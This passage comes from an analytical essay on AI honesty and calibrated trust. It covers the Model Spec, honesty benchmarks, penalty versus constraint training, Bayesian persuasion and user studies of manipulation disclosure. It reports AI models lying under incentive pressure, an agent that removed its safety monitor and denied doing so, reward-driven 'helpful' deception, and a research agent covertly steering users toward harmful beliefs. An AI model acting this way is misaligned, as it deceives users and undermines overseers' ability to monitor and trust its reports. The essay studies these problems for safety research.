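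Under the FTC's test, what the model knows is irrelevant, and a survey of users would decide the case. A company could be liable for a correct confidence figure if a survey found that 15% of users took high confidence to mean that the system had checked the answer, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did, and the display encouraged that belief. If users formed that belief on their own, the case would look more like International Harvester's. A gradual distortion, like the one Li and Steyvers measured when people read 50% as 65%, would be harder to classify, because people still understand what the figure refers to.

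A company can meet the FTC's standard without modelling each user, because the test refers to a reasonable member of the audience. The standard resembles a duty to correct likely misreadings, with "significant minority" as the threshold. It also does not excuse a false figure that leaves people with the right belief about one answer but misleads them about something else that matters to them.

### How well models keep honesty rules

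A model may not follow the rules written for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for how models should behave, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a "north star". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The October 2025 version contains the same admission.

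Outside researchers have tried to measure how far models depart from their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those rules. Their software turned each statement into test prompts and had language models judge whether the answers complied. They were especially interested in whether a developer's models would pass when the developer's own model was the judge, which is a minimum standard. They found inconsistencies throughout, with gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

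That figure covers many kinds of rules, including those about tone and safety, so it is not a rate of dishonesty. The method also gives stronger evidence of failure than of success. If a model and its judge come from the same company, both may apply the rule wrongly in the same way, and the judge will approve answers that a person would reject.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty more directly. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally to establish its normal answer, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to answer differently, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. They counted the second answer as a lie if it contradicted the first. This resembles the check that Arghal's mathematics experiment suggests for inflated confidence. No model was honest in more than about half of cases. Larger models were more accurate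 but not more honest.

Many of those prompts gave the model a role or told it whose interests to serve. The Model Spec might permit some of the resulting lies, since a developer can explicitly instruct a model to mislead. This makes little difference to the user, who gets a false answer either way.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported less unprompted deception than in its earlier model o3. It estimated that 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, for instance because the model claimed to have done something it had not, compared with 4.8% for o3. OpenAI also tested both models on questions that depended on images, with the images removed. The older model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

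A 2.1% chance of deception is low for one response, but the risk accumulates over many. If each response carried that risk independently, someone who received 50 would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one deceptive response. Deceptive responses probably cluster in certain kinds of task, though, so many users would see none and a few would see a lot.

In March 2026, OpenAI published Guo and Wolfe's test suite, which measures how well models follow the Spec as a whole. OpenAI had already released the prompts it used to test an earlier edition and put the Spec in the public domain, so outsiders can build their own tests. But developers can train on published prompts, so a model may pass the tests without having learned the rules.

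Later models still break honesty rules, sometimes in more serious ways. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a week before the new Spec appeared, that an OpenAI agent removed a monitor meant to keep it safe and afterwards denied this. Such a denial plainly breaks the rule that a model should be forthright about its actions. A single incident is little evidence of how often this happens. But OpenAI evidently had an independent record to compare with the agent's answer, and users who ask an agent what it has done usually don't.

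Testing before release can't rule out such failures. Sahbane and colleagues could use shielding to check every situation in a tiny game, but a company testing a language model sees only a sample of its behavior. The company has to decide how much deception in that sample is too much, and the Model Spec doesn't give a threshold.

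## Pursuing accurate trust within a limit of honesty

Designers could let an AI system pursue accurate user trust with any message that a rule against deception permits. The rule would exclude deceptive messages, since the goal of accurate trust only ranks messages and doesn't rule any out. The system would then use the goal to choose among the remaining messages, which the rule doesn't rank. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose this kind of arrangement for AI systems in general.

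### Good results by honest means

Kazeev and Phan argue mainly against training AI to match people's preferences. People say they want accurate, honest answers but tend to reward agreement, so a model trained on their approval learns to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan would instead grade models on results, judging a business plan by whether the business succeeds and medical advice by whether it improves people's health.

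Grading by results also has a weakness, called "the paternalism loophole". Patients may be more likely to stick to a treatment if a system exaggerates its benefits, runners may keep training for a marathon if it inflates their chances, and someone may abandon a doomed business plan if it leaves out facts. If training rewards only the result, a helpful lie scores higher than an honest answer that helps less, so the model learns to deceive people for their own good, even if nobody intends it to. Vodrahalli's software learned to overstate confidence when its only objective was to improve a simulated user's answers.

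Kazeev and Phan's solution comes from constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option among those that meet fixed conditions. The objective is competence, which roughly means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so the model may not lie, however good the result would be. The model can always satisfy the constraints by refusing, but refusing doesn't solve the user's problem, so Kazeev and Phan treat it as a last resort.

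This is close to Nozick's view of rights, applied to training a machine. The paper argues for this approach but doesn't test it, and its objective is competence rather than accurate trust. If a designer makes accurate trust the objective instead, the same loophole appears whenever a false signal would bring the user's belief closer to the truth.

When honesty and good results conflict, Kazeev and Phan still let the model choose how to frame information, what to emphasize and when to disclose each part, as an honest clinician does. A doctor might give a treatment's success rate before discussing its side effects, but could not invent the success rate.

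It is less clear where emphasis becomes dishonest. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty excludes false, misleading, or "strategically incomplete" output, at least when the model produces it to win approval. But when they state the hard limit, they mention only asserting what the model represents as false. Their discussion of the European right to be forgotten offers some guidance. That law requires some services to leave out certain information about people, which is strategic incompleteness by their definition. They would have a model comply as narrowly as the law allows and, where it legally can, tell users about the omission.

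They also concede that honesty cannot be absolute in practice, because users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for asking for a sales pitch. They settle for a higher standard than the surrounding society's, under which the model writes the pitch but does not fabricate a testimonial. In their view, only the strictness of enforcement is open to compromise. But a company that wanted to loosen the constraint could make the same argument.

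### A choice among five messages

The hypothetical system from earlier is right 90% of the time, but its user discounts its claims. It can now send any of five messages. The beliefs in the table are invented.

| Message | User's belief afterwards | Squared error | False statement | Deliberate false impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am right 90% of the time" | 70% | 0.04 | No | No |
| "I am right 99% of the time" | 88% | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
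| "90 of my last 100 answers were right" | 84% | 0.0036 | No | No |
| Ten past successes, with no failures shown | 90% | 0 | No | Yes |
| Nothing | 60% | 0.09 | No | No |

A system instructed only to make trust accurate shows the ten successes, because they bring the error to zero. Adding a ban on false statements does not change this, since all ten are real. A ban on deliberately creating false impressions rules out both the ten successes and the "99%" claim, so the best remaining option is the track record, "90 of my last 100".

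The ten successes leave the user with exactly the right belief about the system's reliability but a false belief about the evidence. The user thinks the ten answers are a fair sample, and the system chose them to produce that mistake. A user who knew how the system had picked them would learn almost nothing from them and would keep an estimate near 60%, since a system that is right only half the time could also find ten successes to show.

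A ban on false impressions therefore has to cover beliefs about the evidence as well as beliefs about reliability. Otherwise it would permit any trick that leaves the user with the right estimate of reliability. Some measures of deception have this gap. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures with people's ratings of how deceptive a dialogue was, and found that the best match was "belief misalignment", the distance between the listener's final belief and the truth. This may work well when a deceiver wants the listener to be wrong. But if it were applied only to the user's belief about reliability, the honest "90%" would score as more deceptive than "99%", and the ten successes would not count as deceptive at all.

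The ban also has to apply only to what the system does on purpose. Even the track record leaves the user's belief six points too low, so a rule against leaving any false belief would exclude all five messages. Preventing misreading would be a separate duty.

Honesty does little harm in this example. A user who believes the system is right 84% of the time makes a worse choice only if they would be right between 84% and 90% of the time alone. Someone who would be right 87% of the time works alone and makes 13 errors per hundred tasks, where the system would have made 10. If "90%" were the only honest message about reliability, the loss would affect everyone whose own accuracy was between 70% and 90%. Much of the conflict between honesty and accurate trust can therefore come from having too few convincing honest messages. This is a reason to keep the target of accurate trust alongside the ban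 on deception, because the target rewards designers for finding more convincing honest messages. Only an experiment could show whether real users believe a track record more readily than a percentage.

A system can also report its track record selectively. A system with 90% accuracy will usually get between 84 and 96 of 100 answers right. If it could choose which run of 100 to report, it might pick one with 96 right answers to raise this user's belief to 90%. Designers can prevent this by fixing the reporting period in advance. Kazeev and Phan similarly recommend choosing the measure for grading results before the system produces any output.

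### A ban or a price

Designers could penalize deception instead of banning it, by adding a penalty λ to the score of every deceptive message. Lower scores are better. The ten successes would then score λ and the track record 0.0036, so the penalty would change the system's choice only if λ were greater than 0.0036.

The penalty needed to prevent deception depends on the user. If someone's confidence was only 75% after seeing the track record, the error would be 0.0225, and a penalty of 0.01 would no longer be enough.

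Kazeev and Phan also recommend proper scoring rules, which reward a system for reporting its real estimate. Such a rule scores the probability the system states, not the user's resulting belief, which is what the target measures. Saying "99%" instead of "90%" adds 0.0081 to the system's expected Brier penalty but cuts the user's squared error by 0.0396, so "99%" still scores better than "90%" if designers simply add the two scores. The rule also cannot penalise the ten successes, because they include no probability.

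Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a separate paper about training methods, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for requirements that designers do not intend to trade away. Designers choose the penalty for breaking a requirement, but how often the system breaks it also depends on how much it gains by doing so. Suppose the reduction in squared error from deceiving a user varies evenly between 0 and 0.04, and the system deceives whenever this gain exceeds the penalty. With a penalty of 0.0036, it deceives 91% of users. Cutting that to 1% requires a penalty of 0.0396. If the system then meets more sceptical users, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 0.08, it deceives about half of them under the same penalty.

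Finding the right penalty can take many attempts. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, designers want a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Searching for a suitable penalty took seven training runs, whereas a method that works with the requirement directly can produce such a network in one.

Sometimes no penalty gives the same answer as a limit. In the simplest example, the task is to make cos x as small as possible, with x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. With a penalty instead of a limit, the task is to minimise cos x + c sin x. When c is below 1, the answer is 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, it is 0 degrees, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. When c is exactly 1, 0 and 90 degrees are equally good, and both are better than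 30. Similarly, raising the penalty on deception could switch a system from misleading people to refusing to answer them, without ever producing the useful, honest behaviour in between.

A constraint also makes designers easier to hold accountable than a penalty does, because it sets a limit that other people can check and dispute, such as no deceptive messages or fewer than one in ten thousand. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement too, but the change can look like routine tuning.

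Training with a constraint does not guarantee honesty because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and break it on new data. Their example method still applies a penalty, which rises while the model is over the limit and can fall once it is safely under. The constraint also needs a sound measure of deception. If designers constrained belief misalignment about reliability, training would push the system towards the ten successes.

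### Steering a decision without deceiving anyone

An honest message can still serve its sender more than its receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. He must report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

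The judge acquits everyone without an investigation and convicts the guilty 30% with a perfect one. The prosecutor wins more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
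| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows only 30 of them are guilty. Her beliefs are perfectly calibrated, because half of the people she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty. But she reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

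An AI system could do the same by choosing how to check its own work. Suppose a coding assistant writes software fixes, 30% of which work. Thorough tests would pass only the working fixes, but the assistant's developer chooses lax tests that also pass three in seven of the broken ones. The assistant truthfully reports that a fix has passed and that half of all passing fixes work. A user who installs any fix with at least an even chance of working will install 60% of them. If the developer earns a fee for each installation, lax tests bring in twice as much as thorough ones.

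Both the non-deception constraint and the target of accurate trust, measured by the difference between b and p, allow this. The assistant says nothing false and creates no false impression. The user's belief also matches the best available estimate, which the lax tests have kept at 50%, so (b − p)² is zero.

Designers can expose the problem by scoring the user's belief against the actual outcome. The expected squared error is then 0.21 with no tests, 0.15 with the lax tests and 0 with the thorough ones. The two ways of scoring rank messages identically, but they can rank tests differently because the choice of tests can change p.

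Telling the user about the tests would not help, because the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. Letting the user or an independent body choose the tests would help, as would requiring thorough tests where practical. Such a requirement goes beyond non-deception, because it concerns what the system finds out as well as what it says.

Users can also protect themselves by requiring more confidence before they act. If the judge convicted only when her belief in guilt reached a threshold t above 30%, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in at most 0.3 / t of cases. At a threshold of 90%, that is 33%, barely more than the 30% of defendants who are guilty. An AI system has the most room to steer users who will act on moderate confidence.

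In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) find a similar problem when an expert makes daily forecasts. The decision-maker knows nothing about the expert's strategy and checks only whether past forecasts matched what happened. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one.

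A vaguer expert could say "60%" after two-thirds of wet days and one-third of dry days, and "40%" the rest of the time. Over a long period it would rain on 60% of the "60%" days and 40% of the "40%" days, so this expert would pass the test too. An expert who always said 100% or 0% would fail it. Jain and Perchet prove that, when the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an informed expert can gain as much in the long run as someone who, like the prosecutor, commits to a method of persuasion in advance. They also describe a financial platform whose users spend less time on it when its forecasts are precise, so vague forecasts may be its best strategy.

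An honesty rule does help here, since an expert who says "60%" when their real estimate is 80% is misreporting it. But enforcing the rule requires access to the real estimate. Someone who sees only the forecasts and the weather cannot tell whether the expert is being vague or has no better estimate.

### A chatbot that compares two estimates of trust

Giving people more control requires showing them how a system is trying to influence their trust. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance. They warn that an assistant can steer its user by selecting which true facts to present, and suggest that agents should keep an explicit, revisable record of what they infer about a person and why.

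Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that keeps a simple record of this kind. The record contains two estimates between 0 and 1, one of how much the user trusts the chatbot and one of how trustworthy it is. The trust estimate depends mostly on whether the user accepts each answer, and partly on the user's ratings. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, the system classifies the user as trusting the chatbot too much or too little.

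The design includes two responses to misplaced trust. One is a fixed message telling over-trusting users to check the output carefully and under-trusting users that the system generally performs well. The other is a prompt instructing the language model to change the answer itself, for example by correcting it, explaining more or stating uncertainty.

Ding and colleagues tested the chatbot with 15 people, who worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks for a total of 144 logged steps. Without the participants' knowledge, the researchers prompted the model themselves and sometimes inserted errors.

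The estimates were a weak basis for influencing anyone. Trustworthiness started at 0.925 for everyone, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark, MMLU. Initial trust was between 0.54 and 0.75, so the system classified all 15 people as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered any questions, although nobody had measured how well the chatbot handled these tasks. Ding and colleagues now recommend starting from evidence about the task, or making no judgement until there is some.

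After that, the trustworthiness estimate changed only when a researcher recorded an event and judged how serious it was. The system could also register over-trust before the user had a chance to react. In one session, the researchers inserted an error and lowered the trustworthiness estimate to 0.49 while estimated trust was still 0.88. After the participant saw and rated the answer, estimated trust fell to 0.65.

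The two responses differ in how far users can judge them for themselves.

| | Message to the user | Prompt to the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The message and both estimates | Only the resulting answer |
| What it can change | How the user reads the answer | The answer itself |
| How the user can contest it | Check the answer and ignore the message | Only by objecting to the answer, unless the system reveals the prompt |
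| Steps on which estimated trust changed | 5 of 26 over-trust steps, with the message alone | 19 of 21 steps with a prompt, in all states |

The visible response had little apparent effect, but trust usually changed on steps with a hidden prompt, rising on 14 and falling on 5. This is not good evidence that the prompts caused the changes, because the researchers chose when to use them, often after trust had already dropped. But it does suggest that a system optimised for its effect on trust might come to rely on prompts that users cannot see.

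The type of prompt also matters. When people already trusted the chatbot too much, more explanation raised their trust further on three of four steps. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and estimated trustworthiness on all six steps where people trusted it too much, mainly by raising the estimate. Correcting an answer is an honest way to make trust more accurate, because a better answer deserves more trust. But this result is partly due to the scoring, since the researchers counted every correction as evidence of trustworthiness.

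Prompting a model to correct a mistake probably requires little disclosure. Prompting it to sound less certain because a particular user is too trusting is different, because that changes the user's evidence about the answer. A non-deception constraint would allow this only if the model were actually uncertain. Even then, the user could reasonably want to know that the system had adjusted the wording for them.

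For example, the chatbot could say that it added a caution because the user had accepted the last four answers. The user might reply that they had checked all four, and the system could correct its estimate. Without such a reply, the system cannot tell whether the user checked the answers or accepted them blindly. Ding and colleagues did not test such an exchange, but they propose keeping the evidence behind each estimate, because the gap alone does not show whether the user's trust or the system's reliability caused it.

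### Telling users about manipulative tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could still influence users who could see how it was trying to do so. In the online experiment, an agent gave 488 people advice on everyday topics while secretly steering them towards a belief that served its harmful aim. For instance, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

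About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic, how it might work on them and which hidden aim it might serve. A summary covered the whole conversation.

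Participants rated how true the target belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points with or without the disclosures.

Trust in the agent fell too. On a seven-point scale, people rated its good intentions 5.0 on average without the disclosures and 3.5 with them. People who saw the disclosures also considered the agent less reliable, ethical, sincere and capable, and its advice more biased. Their intention to follow the advice also fell, but less than their opinion of the agent's ethics and intentions did.

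Lower trust was appropriate here, since the agent was trying to harm its users. But Smith and colleagues did not measure whether people's trust matched the quality of the advice, and they did not show similar disclosures to people talking to an honest agent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether disclosure helps people distinguish good advice from bad or makes them suspicious of all advice. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation to everyone, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart weakened more among those who had seen the disclosures.

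The researchers also tested the notice, labels, explanations and summary together in a single session, so it is unclear which part worked or how long the effect would last. In interviews, 12 people who tried an earlier version made little use of a detailed panel beside the conversation and preferred short labels with more detail available on request. This matters for any system that explains its estimates of trust, because users can contest only the explanations they read.

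Nobody has run the same experiment with an agent that manipulates people towards accurate trust. If disclosure weakened its influence as much, covert steering would be a poor way to inform users who might find out about it. Among the five messages, the ten successes give a user no reason to be impressed once they learn that the system picked them, but the user can still rely on the figure for the last 100 answers after learning why the system reported it. Designers could therefore ask whether each message would still work if the user knew why the system had chosen it. The lax software tests would pass this check, so it cannot replace scoring beliefs against outcomes.

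Disclosure also requires knowing which tactics a system is using. Smith and colleagues took this information from the agent's own plan, since the agent had to choose a tactic before writing each reply. They had first tried to identify tactics from the text, but two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. A trust-aware system could supply similar information, because it estimates the user's trust before deciding how to respond. The disclosures would be accurate only if that record were accurate, and a system that concealed its real reasons could produce reassuring labels for manipulative replies.
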